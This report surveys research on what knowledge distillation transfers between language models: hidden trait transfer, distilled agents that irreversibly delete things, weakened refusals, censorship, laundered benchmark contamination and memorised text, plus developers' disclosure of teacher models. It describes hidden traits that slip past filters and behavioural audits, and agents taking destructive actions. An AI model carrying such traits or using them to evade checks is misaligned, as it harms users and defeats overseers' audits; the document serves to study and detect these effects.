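In IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud said that the researchers did not know exactly how the effect worked. Researchers have since looked for the signal inside the model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector affects everything the teacher writes, including numbers. Training a copy of the same model to reproduce those numbers installs a similar vector in the copy, which also changes its answers about animals.

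They checked this by intervening on both models. When they removed the vector from the teacher but left the system prompt in place, the students acquired almost none of the trait. Cancelling the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best were those the vector could induce directly in an untrained model. For frogs, giraffes, rabbits and raccoons, the vector had no effect on the model's favourite animal, and the preference did not transfer.

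This account also covers prompted teachers, which the theorem does not. Under this account, different models rarely pass traits to each other through numbers because each model represents a concept such as "owl" with a different direction. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's trait vectors to OLMo, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

Liu and colleagues describe the same process as a gradual drift. They start with the preference gap, the logarithm of a sequence's probability under the biased prompt minus its average under neutral prompts. Averaged over everything the biased teacher writes, this gap equals a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Training on sequences with positive gaps tends to push the student toward the trait.

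A single sequence's gap only weakly predicts the student's movement after one step, with a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues also sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85. Small biases add up, as in the digit experiment. Their theorem covers any number of steps, but it shows only that the student drifts towards the trait if the accumulated signal exceeds the accumulated noise. It does not predict when that will happen.

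Liu and colleagues used the drift to build a safeguard. They measured movement along the trait's direction throughout training and penalised any movement outside a narrow range. In Qwen, this cut misaligned answers from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent and the owl preference from 30.7 to 1.7 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. The method requires a developer to know which trait to measure. The Llama student drifted towards the malicious trait but gave misaligned answers only 0.6 per cent of the time, so an auditor's behavioural test can miss a change inside the model.

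Researchers disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and only with adaptive optimizers, which scale the step for each parameter separately. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it in a 160-million-parameter model by updating every parameter with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. Neither condition is therefore necessary in every model, though the effect may be harder to produce without them.

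### Teachers and students from different models

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student share starting weights, so it leaves open whether traits can also transfer without them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they cannot, because the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers is essentially random and differs between networks.

Tang and colleagues tested this question with small Pythia and OLMo models, some of which differ only in their initial random weights or the order of their training text. They fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 4 per cent of runs.

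| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial random weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights and order of text | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually much weaker. Only the top row meets the theorem's condition, which applies to the weights at the start of distillation. Two models that begin pretraining with the same random weights end it with different ones, so they don't meet the condition. The strongest transfers between Pythia models also tended to come from long training that damaged the student's command of language, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

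Some of the signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number, rather than a hidden code. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number appeared first in the teacher's sequences, then generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences retained 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Earlier experiments with larger chat models had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so how much of the transfer comes from number frequencies seems to depend on the model.

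Results differed again with on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. The teacher can therefore raise the probability of "bear" even if the word never appears in the text. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Among the small Pythia models, using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues also tested a variant that used only the teacher's most probable tokens. When they removed animal names from the targets, almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

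Distillation normally runs from a large model to a small one, but the preference did not transfer more easily in that direction. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little of it from any of them.

### Unsafe actions by AI agents

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* describes a more realistic test than passing on a harmless preference for owls through number sequences. It uses AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Dang, Xie and Younis fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right action. This teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as reading files. The researchers discarded any plan that used a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "delete", "remove" and "wipe". They trained a student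 on the remaining plans, an average of 145 short ones, and tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks in which both destructive and harmless actions were possible.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. But part of this rise did not come from a habit of deletion, because the rate also rose in the control students. It was 16.4 per cent for a student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks, and 6.9 per cent for one whose teacher had learned reversible alternatives to deletion in the same format. All the teachers wrote short, direct plans, which trained the students to commit to an action immediately.

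In a second test, the agents could investigate before acting, and the software carried out their actions. Both control students' rates of destructive first actions were now within two percentage points of the original model's. The deletion teacher's student still began with a destructive action in 24.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 4.9 per cent for the control trained in the same format. It irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 11.2 per cent for that control and 6.4 per cent for the original model.

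The study also paired models of different sizes and families, which appears to conflict with the shared-start condition. These are the results for the single-step test, with three training runs per pair.

| Teacher | Student | Student before training | Individual runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% | 16.0% |
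| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% | 25.5% |

The mixed pairs have no control students of their own. The 8B student of the 3B teacher reached 16.0 per cent, about the same as the 8B control student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks. This result therefore does not show that a tendency to delete passed between models of different sizes. Results also vary so much between runs that one or two runs could easily be misleading.

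The test with executed actions gives better evidence. The 3B student of the 8B teacher chose a destructive action first in 31.3 per cent of episodes, up from 12.4 per cent before training. The 8B controls barely changed in this test, which makes it less likely that distillation in general caused the increase, but only a 3B control could rule that out.

Even if a control confirmed the transfer, the result would not contradict the theorem, which does not rule out trait transfer between models with different starting weights. The plans also contain much more meaning than number sequences do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The 3B student could have learned the trait from visible features of the plans, such as their wording or choice of tools.

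### Filtering as a safeguard

Developers commonly filter a teacher's text before training a student on it. This removes explicit examples of bad behaviour, but these experiments show that the absence of such examples is poor evidence that the student will behave well. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from a control teacher's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

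For the agent study, Dang and colleagues added a second language model to check the plans that had passed the keyword filter. It caught all five destructive plans in a trial run, but removed only one of the 1,200 real plans. Students retrained on the remaining plans chose destruction first in an average of 41.8 per cent of trials, up from 35.5 per cent before the extra check. The rise is well within the variation between runs, and there is no sign that the extra check helped.

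The keyword filter may have created some of the signal. It kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the deletion teacher's 400 plans in the three runs, but almost all of the control teachers' plans. The selection of remaining tasks could therefore pass information about the teacher to the student, even if every remaining plan was harmless. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with larger Qwen models the filter kept most of the data and the students still became more destructive.

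In on-policy distillation, a text filter does not cover the teacher's probabilities. A developer would also have to inspect or restrict those probabilities, which Tang and colleagues could do only because they knew which animals to look for.

An auditor who has the student's weights may be able to look for the trait directly. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, introduced weight lens, a method that uses the weights of a single trained model. It identified the planted trait in nearly every student, including traits that did not show up in the images generated using the student. With this method, the auditor would not need to find the teacher, though the results would not reveal which model the teacher was.

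The trait found in a student may also differ from the one in its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours in Qwen2.5-7B and found clusters of related preferences, where training a student on data from a teacher with one preference also strengthened others in the cluster. An auditor who looks only for a teacher with the student's favourite colour might therefore miss the right teacher.

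Someone could also use the effect to poison other developers' models, although Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

### From planted traits to released models

A researcher who plants a trait knows what to look for and usually makes it strong enough to affect almost everything the teacher writes. A trait that arises on its own during training may be weaker or appear only in certain situations. Dang and colleagues tested one conditional trait by training a teacher that was much more likely to delete things when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its students inherited none of this behaviour. The researchers caution that the teacher's training may have been too weak, so the result does not show that conditional traits are safe.

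The strength of a trait in the teacher is also a poor predictor of how much of it students acquire. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that mentioned the preference. Moving those mentions from the end of each document to the start left the teachers about as biased, but their students acquired much less of the preference. If nobody planted a trait, an auditor would not know which training text produced it or how that text was arranged.

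Most of the students in these experiments were already trained models, fine-tuned on at most a few tens of thousands of short examples. Llama 4 Maverick learned from Behemoth during pretraining, on trillions of tokens. The two models have different architectures, so they could not have started from the same weights. The number experiments suggest that hidden signals would transfer weakly between such models, but nobody has tested this at anywhere near that scale. A trait might also transfer without a hidden signal, since pretraining text covers almost every subject and Maverick could have learned Behemoth's preferences from probabilities that openly reflected them.

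The experiments are much closer to Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's use of specialist teachers copied from the same model as the student. These pairs nearly meet the shared-start condition, and the student learns from the teachers' probabilities, which transmitted preferences even between unrelated models in tests by Tang and colleagues. If a coding specialist picked up an unwanted habit during reinforcement learning, the student might still learn it even if the specialist's scores were used only on coding prompts.

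## Tests of students before and after distillation

Developers who train a student by distillation usually don't intend to plant a trait in it. An evaluator can find out what distillation did to the student by giving it the same tests before and after training. This is easy when the student started as a released model, because anyone can download the original. But the teacher may be responsible for only some of the changes that the tests find.

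### Students that learned refusals and became less safe

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something harmful despite its safety training. Jailbreaks tend to work better in languages with little training text, such as Bengali or Swahili. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by distilling refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. They collected its answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. They then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answers were unsafe. The teacher gave unsafe answers 3.1 per cent of the time.

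| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases in unsafe answers for Qwen and Gemma, but Llama's increase was well within the range expected from chance. Gemma ended up with seven times the unsafe answer rate of its teacher, o1-mini, so copying the teacher's rate cannot alone explain the result. Larger students also became less safe, by 6.8 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o rated answers slightly more harshly than people did, labeling 150 of a sample of 300 unsafe, compared with 136 for people.

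The researchers mainly suspect the kind of answer o1-mini gave. Another model classed 57 per cent of its answers as simple refusals and 33 per cent as "boundary" answers, which engage with a sensitive subject without becoming unsafe. A small student might learn from boundary answers to engage, but not where to stop. After training on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen were safer than at the start, and Gemma's increase was less than half as large. Leaving out the other answers also made the training set much smaller, which could have limited the damage but would not explain why Llama and Qwen improved.

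All three students also got worse at school maths, whichever set of refusals they were trained on. Llama's score fell from 70 per cent to 63 after training on all the answers, and to 61 after training on simple refusals. The narrow training itself probably made the students lose some of their earlier abilities.

A jailbreak rate also depends on how well the student writes the language. After distillation, Qwen gave fewer incoherent or irrelevant answers in Swahili and Javanese, and more unsafe ones. Before distillation, it may have failed to answer some harmful questions because its Swahili was poor rather than because it refused, so part of the increase could reflect better Swahili. Evaluators can check for this by counting incoherent answers separately from safe ones.

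### Harmless training data and the prompt template

Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models from larger models of the same families. They trained the small models on about 15,000 everyday instructions with reference answers, using a loss that gave equal weight to these answers and to the teacher's soft targets.

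The researchers varied the prompt template, the formatting around each instruction. A chat template adds special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, while the plain version omits them. For comparison, they fine-tuned each student on the same data without a teacher. They then tested every model in the chat format. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from two collections, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

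| Student and test | Before | Plain, no teacher | Plain, with teacher | Chat, no teacher | Chat, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 12.2% | 29.8% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 20.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
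| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 35.2% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Every student distilled in the chat format complied more often than before distillation, and more often than the same student distilled in the plain format. The format made the biggest difference for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, where compliance rose by 35 points with the chat format and by 3 points with the plain format.

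The students also learned less with the plain template. Gemma's score for how closely its answers to ordinary instructions match reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with the plain template and to 30.2 with the chat template. The students trained with the plain template may therefore have stayed safer partly because they changed less. Budathoki and colleagues doubt this, because Llama distilled with the plain template was less useful than Llama fine-tuned with the chat template and no teacher, yet complied with more HarmBench requests. But those two models differ in both template and whether they had a teacher, so the comparison cannot show whether changing less kept the students safer.

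The test format also affects the results. In the chat format, the Qwen student distilled with the plain template looked as safe as the original model. Without the chat markers, it complied with 57.7 per cent of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 44.9 per cent for the original. An evaluator who used only the developer's recommended format would have missed the difference.

In another experiment, the researchers varied whether the teacher and student used the chat template. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench was 18.3 per cent when only the student used it, 16.9 per cent when only the teacher did, and 51.4 per cent when both did. The paper concludes that the student's template is the main cause of the loss of safety, but the 1.4-point difference between the first two results is weak evidence for that, and the large loss occurred only when both models used the chat template.

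The researchers also looked in the students for the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, which Konig and colleagues had used to weaken their teachers. In Gemma, chat-format distillation turned this direction far from its original position (cosine similarity 0.53), while plain-format distillation left it almost unchanged (0.99). But the similarity was also high (0.97) in the plain-format Llama student, whose compliance on HarmBench had more than doubled. An auditor who finds the direction intact would therefore still have to test the model's refusals.

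### Telling an inherited trait from a lost safeguard

A student that complies with harmful requests more often after distillation may have picked up its teacher's willingness to help with them. It may also have lost some of its own safety training, which can happen in any fine-tuning. A developer could fix the first problem by choosing another teacher, but that might not help with the second.

A control student can tell them apart, and its training answers can come from people as well as from a teacher without the trait. The change in the distilled student then has two parts:

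total change = (control − original model) + (distilled student − control)

The first part would have happened without the teacher, and the teacher added the second. In the experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, the students without a teacher can serve as controls. These are the results for three of the chat-format students, in percentage points.

| Student and test | Total change | Change without the teacher | Added by the teacher |
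|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | +35.3 | +37.1 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | +13.1 | +14.3 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | +27.6 | +10.3 | +17.3 |

Gemma and Qwen lost a safeguard, but their teachers contributed almost nothing to the loss. Llama's teacher did make the loss worse, but this control cannot show why. The teacher might have been more willing to help with harmful requests, or learning from any soft targets might have weakened the safeguard in this particular student.

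Tracing a specific trait to the teacher requires a control student trained by a different teacher, one as similar as possible to the first teacher except for the trait. Konig and colleagues used such a control, and so did *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. The student that picked up the habit of deleting things still scored 65.7 per cent on MMLU and 73.2 per cent on school maths, close to the original model's 68.4 and 70.4, so ordinary benchmarks would have given little sign of the habit.

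Zhang and colleagues compared their students only with the original models. They suggest that distillation may have amplified small weaknesses in o1-mini, but their results would look much the same if the students had forgotten their own safety training. A control trained on human-written answers to the same prompts would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Censorship in students of DeepSeek's models

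DeepSeek's models refuse many questions about Chinese politics, or answer them with stock statements that favour the Chinese government. Most Western models answer the same questions normally, so this behaviour is easy to recognise in a student.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as harmful. The six small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 each censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of these prompts. DeepSeek-V3, which generated some of these models' training text, censored 13.4 per cent.

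The training text probably contained very little about China, since most of it was reasoning problems. To test the effect of including more, Naseh and colleagues added a few of the censored Taiwan prompts, with their stock answers, to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the result. With 10 added examples, the student censored 82 per cent of 200 other prompts about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 per cent. It scored 81 per cent on a maths test, compared with 85 per cent for a student trained without the censored examples.

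The student also began to censor other sensitive subjects, and it skipped its reasoning on some ordinary science questions. Distillation can therefore pass on censorship from very few examples. The content of their training text seems to have kept DeepSeek's own students from learning to censor.

In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT tested whether censorship would pass from a teacher model to its student through training on an unrelated subject. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to solve finance problems. Cyril Gorlla, the company's founder, posted the results under the username cgorlla in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

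CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a question about China with a similar one about somewhere else. One pair covered the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. A model that is reluctant to discuss any atrocity would score badly on both questions, so the gap between the two scores isolates special treatment of China. Four other models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched human scores on a sample. On the main political questions, the teacher's gap was 45 points, while every student's gap after distillation was within one point of its gap before.

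CTGT's test carefully measured a case where transfer was unlikely, because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China and the teacher and student did not share starting weights. One critic quoted a passage from the report that lists 176 on-policy examples and 181 fine-tuning answers, far fewer than the 10,000 number sequences common in experiments on hidden transfer. Several commenters called the result obvious. Gorlla replied that expected results still need evidence, and that businesses commonly distill models for narrow tasks like this one.

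The result is reassuring for such a business, but it does not cover a student trained on general questions, where ten censored answers might be enough to transfer the censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not test prompts that trigger general safety rules. The headline is misleading because GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's censorship, so the experiment did not remove any. CTGT plans to test a Chinese student such as Qwen next, and censorship could be more likely to transfer to that kind of model.

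### Style without ability

Distillation can also make a student look more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But in targeted tests, the students had closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT on tasks the training data did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and the raters often missed the difference.

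This finding applies to the imitation models of 2023, not to all distillation. DeepSeek's student models trained on long worked solutions and became much better at maths. An evaluator can avoid the mistake by using questions with checkable answers on subjects outside the training data.

A student can pick up its teacher's name. The post *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes fine-tuning one model on answers from different sources and then asking it what it was. After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, the model called itself Claude in 52.8 per cent of samples, compared with 2.8 per cent after training on human-written answers. After training on GPT-4o's answers, it called itself GPT in 70.5 per cent of samples. But it also did so in 45.5 per cent after training on the human-written answers, much more often than before any training. Without the human-written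 control, an evaluator would have attributed the whole increase to GPT-4o's answers.

### Test answers that reach a student through its teacher

A benchmark score means little if the model has trained on the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Developers usually check for it by searching the training data for the text of the questions. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) showed that distillation can defeat this check.

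In one experiment, a teacher model was trained directly on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, until it got 95 per cent right. A student then learned to match the teacher's outputs on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The student was a two-layer version of BERT, too simple to reason about graduate-level science, and it never saw a GPQA question during training. It scored 73.9 per cent on GPQA, close to the 77.3 per cent scored by OpenAI's o1.

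The researchers also varied α, the teacher's weight in the mixed loss. When α is 0, the student learns only from the correct answers to the medical questions, so this setting is a control without a teacher.

| Weight on the teacher (α) | Student's GPQA score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% |
| 0.1 | 48.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.2% |
| 1 | 74.8% |

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The medical questions alone taught the student nothing useful for GPQA, so the improvement must have come through the teacher's outputs.

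Searching the student's training data for GPQA questions would not have revealed this, because the questions were only in the teacher's training data. Some medical questions resembled GPQA questions, but that cannot explain most of the effect. A student trained on RACE, a reading-comprehension set with hardly any similar questions, still scored 69.2 per cent. In another run, the researchers replaced every answer option in the medical questions with the same string of "a"s, and the student still scored 50 per cent. Something similar happened with the digit classifier that learned to read digits from random noise, where matching a teacher on one kind of input also changed the student's answers on another.

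The contamination also lasted through several generations when Mansurov and colleagues used each student as the teacher of the next. The fifth student still scored 72.2 per cent when it learned from its teacher's outputs alone. With α at 0.6, the score fell from 70.7 per cent for the first student to 54.0 per cent for the fifth. An auditor might therefore have to check the training data of a teacher's teacher.

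It is hard to say how much this inflates the scores of released models. The teacher trained on the test itself, whereas a typical large model might see a few test questions among trillions of tokens. The clearest results also come from small networks that choose between options instead of writing answers. The 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 39.4 per cent on GPQA, but there is no score for the same model trained without a contaminated teacher, so how much of its score came from leaked test data is unknown.

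If the developer does not disclose the teacher, an auditor cannot search the teacher's training data. The auditor can still test the student on new questions that no teacher could have seen, and compare that score with its score on public questions of similar difficulty. Mansurov and colleagues recommend private benchmarks for the same reason, but note that private questions make it harder for others to find errors in the test.

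### Memorised text

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, which may include private or copyrighted material. A student might in principle learn to reproduce text that its teacher memorised.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web passages. They distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages, and trained a control model of the student's size without a teacher. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33 per cent of the passages, the control 0.17 per cent and the student 0.07 per cent.

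The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the control had not, and the student could reproduce 18 of them, or 0.9 per cent. Almost everything else the student memorised was repetitive or predictable text that the control had memorised too. The researchers' explanation is that a hard target forces a small model to give a high probability to the exact next token, even in text it has trouble predicting, while a soft target lets it remain uncertain.

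Training on text the teacher wrote was riskier. The researchers had the teacher continue the opening of each passage and trained another student on the results. This student memorised the same share of passages overall as the first student, but it reproduced 50 that the teacher had memorised and the control had not, about 2.7 times as many as the first.

The risk looks larger when measured as a share of what the student memorised. One Qwen-3 student memorised roughly 700 passages that its teacher had memorised and the control had not. These made up 27 per cent of the student's memorised passages, but only about 2 per cent of the teacher's.

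An earlier study, Dankers and Raunak's *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2025), found that distillation increased memorisation in translation models. Students trained on a teacher's translations reproduced more of the original human translations than models of the same size trained directly on them, even though the students had seen only the 18.4 per cent that their teacher had reproduced. The students also produced about 14 per cent more hallucinations, which are translations unrelated to the source sentence.

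Training on teacher-written text cannot fully explain the difference, because the student that Borkar and colleagues trained that way still memorised less than its control. Translation may be more prone to the problem, since a source sentence has far fewer reasonable translations than the opening of a web page has reasonable continuations.

If a student reproduces a private document, an auditor cannot assume that the developer trained it on that document, because the text could have come from a teacher. A control student can help, but it has to start from the same model as the student being audited. When Borkar and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same passages, the three families had no memorised passages in common.

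## What developers disclose about teachers, and what the law requires

To train a control student, an auditor first has to know which model was the teacher. The auditor can start with the developer's published technical reports, system cards (which describe a model's safety tests) and the training-data summaries that European law now requires. If a developer writes that a model had a teacher, that is good evidence, because developers have little reason to invent one. If the documents don't mention a teacher, that is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because developers rarely have to disclose it.

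### Open-weight models

The French company Mistral names its teachers. *Ministral 3* (2026), its report on a family of small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), identifies Mistral Small 3.1 as the teacher for pretraining and the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1 as the teacher for post-training. Mistral also tried the much stronger Medium 3 as a pretraining teacher, but Small 3.1 produced better students, another example of the capacity gap.

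Even these names leave some doubt about the exact teacher. Mistral found that its 3-billion-parameter student learned more science and maths from a post-trained version of Small 3.1 than from the base version. It also found that, of two internal versions of Medium 3, the one tuned on human preferences was the better teacher. An auditor therefore needs to know the version as well as the name, and outsiders can't get the internal versions.

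Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is more informative about the method than about the teacher. All the Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, learned by distillation. At each position in the pretraining text, Google sampled 256 of the roughly 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary according to the teacher's probabilities. It set the others to zero, rescaled the rest and trained the student on them with a cross-entropy loss. *Gemma 2* (2024), whose recipe Gemma 3 largely follows, gives the loss for teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q as

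loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)

This loss is the forward KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy, −Σ p(x) × log p(x). The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising the loss also minimises the forward KL. An auditor can therefore tell from the published loss whether the KL divergence is forward or reverse.

Google doesn't name Gemma 3's pretraining teacher, and describes the post-training one only as "a large IT teacher", where IT means instruction-tuned. Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Google's Gemini 2.0, and Google says it designed the Gemma models together with Gemini. These facts are consistent with a Gemini teacher but don't prove that Google used one.

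Google does describe its filters. It removed benchmark questions from the pretraining data, but a student can still learn test answers from a teacher that has seen them, as Mansurov and colleagues showed. In post-training it removed unsafe outputs and "mistaken self-identification data", presumably examples in which a model gives the wrong name for itself. Filtering out those examples makes sense for a product, but it also removes one of the easiest clues to a teacher's identity.

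The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both pretraining and post-training as "similar" to Gemma 3's, apart from a new thinking mode, and does not mention a teacher or distillation. Hugging Face inferred from the similarity that Google had used some distillation again. That may be right, but the recipe could have similar data and filters without including a teacher. An auditor should record Gemma 4's teacher as undisclosed.

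The report also says that Google ran the same safety evaluations on Gemma 4 as on its Gemini models, and that every size produced "minimal policy violations". It gives no violation rates, so readers cannot compare the small Gemma models with the large ones, or Gemma with Gemini.

### Training-data summaries in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out the form, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the summary covers synthetic (AI-generated) data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

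Two days earlier, Google had completed the form for Gemma 4. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says that the company used "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models" to generate synthetic data. Google disclosed this in answer to a direct question on the form, but not in its technical report from the same month.

The answer still doesn't identify a teacher, because synthetic data can consist of questions or other material that is not a training target, as well as answers for a student to reproduce. Google does not say which Gemini 3 models it used, how much data they generated, or which of the five Gemma 4 models were trained on it. Google also says it "may use fine-tuned versions of internal models", but not whether it did.

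The form also has a field for "model dependencies", where Google states that Gemma 4 is not a modification of an earlier model. That answer is about where the parameters came from, and a student trained from scratch has no such dependency even if it learned a lot from a teacher. The summary may also omit soft targets, because a developer that used a teacher only to assign probabilities to ordinary web text might conclude that it had generated no synthetic data.

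OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data, along with unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". Some of GPT-6 Astra's training data may therefore have come from another company's model, and readers cannot tell which.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades these summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the group believes need one but for which it found none. The 46 include several of Google's smaller closed models, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Some of the missing summaries may exist, since AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that developers often publish them where readers are unlikely to look.

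AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026) gave Google's summary a C for transparency and noted that it was nearly identical to the one for the Gemini 3 Pro family, so Google may not have written every answer specifically for Gemma. The section on synthetic and other data still scored 100 out of 100 for completeness. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* gave the same section of Anthropic's summary 31.

### Small closed models

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Luna for cheap, high-volume work, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* compares it to the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes the training data of Luna and its sibling Sol in a single paragraph. It lists the public internet, partner companies and "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". AI models are not on the list, but it begins with "including", so it may be incomplete. Because the paragraph covers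 both models together, it doesn't show whether Luna learned anything from Sol.

AIAL, whose researchers specialise in these European summaries, found one for Luna but none for Sol. It suggested that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Luna were the base model for Sol, but it could not tell whether it was.

Anthropic's online descriptions of its models have a similar gap. The description of Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data without naming those models. Inflection AI, a smaller company, comes closer to admitting distillation. Its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), published under a separate California law on training data, says that the company generated some of its datasets "using synthetic distilled data", but does not identify the source model in its list of data sources.

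Developers tend to publish far more about safety tests than about teacher models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, which covers a small model, has sections on sabotage, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), help with weapons, and third-party assessments. The results help in deciding how to deploy Haiku, but they don't show where any of its behaviour came from.

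### When the teacher stays inside the company

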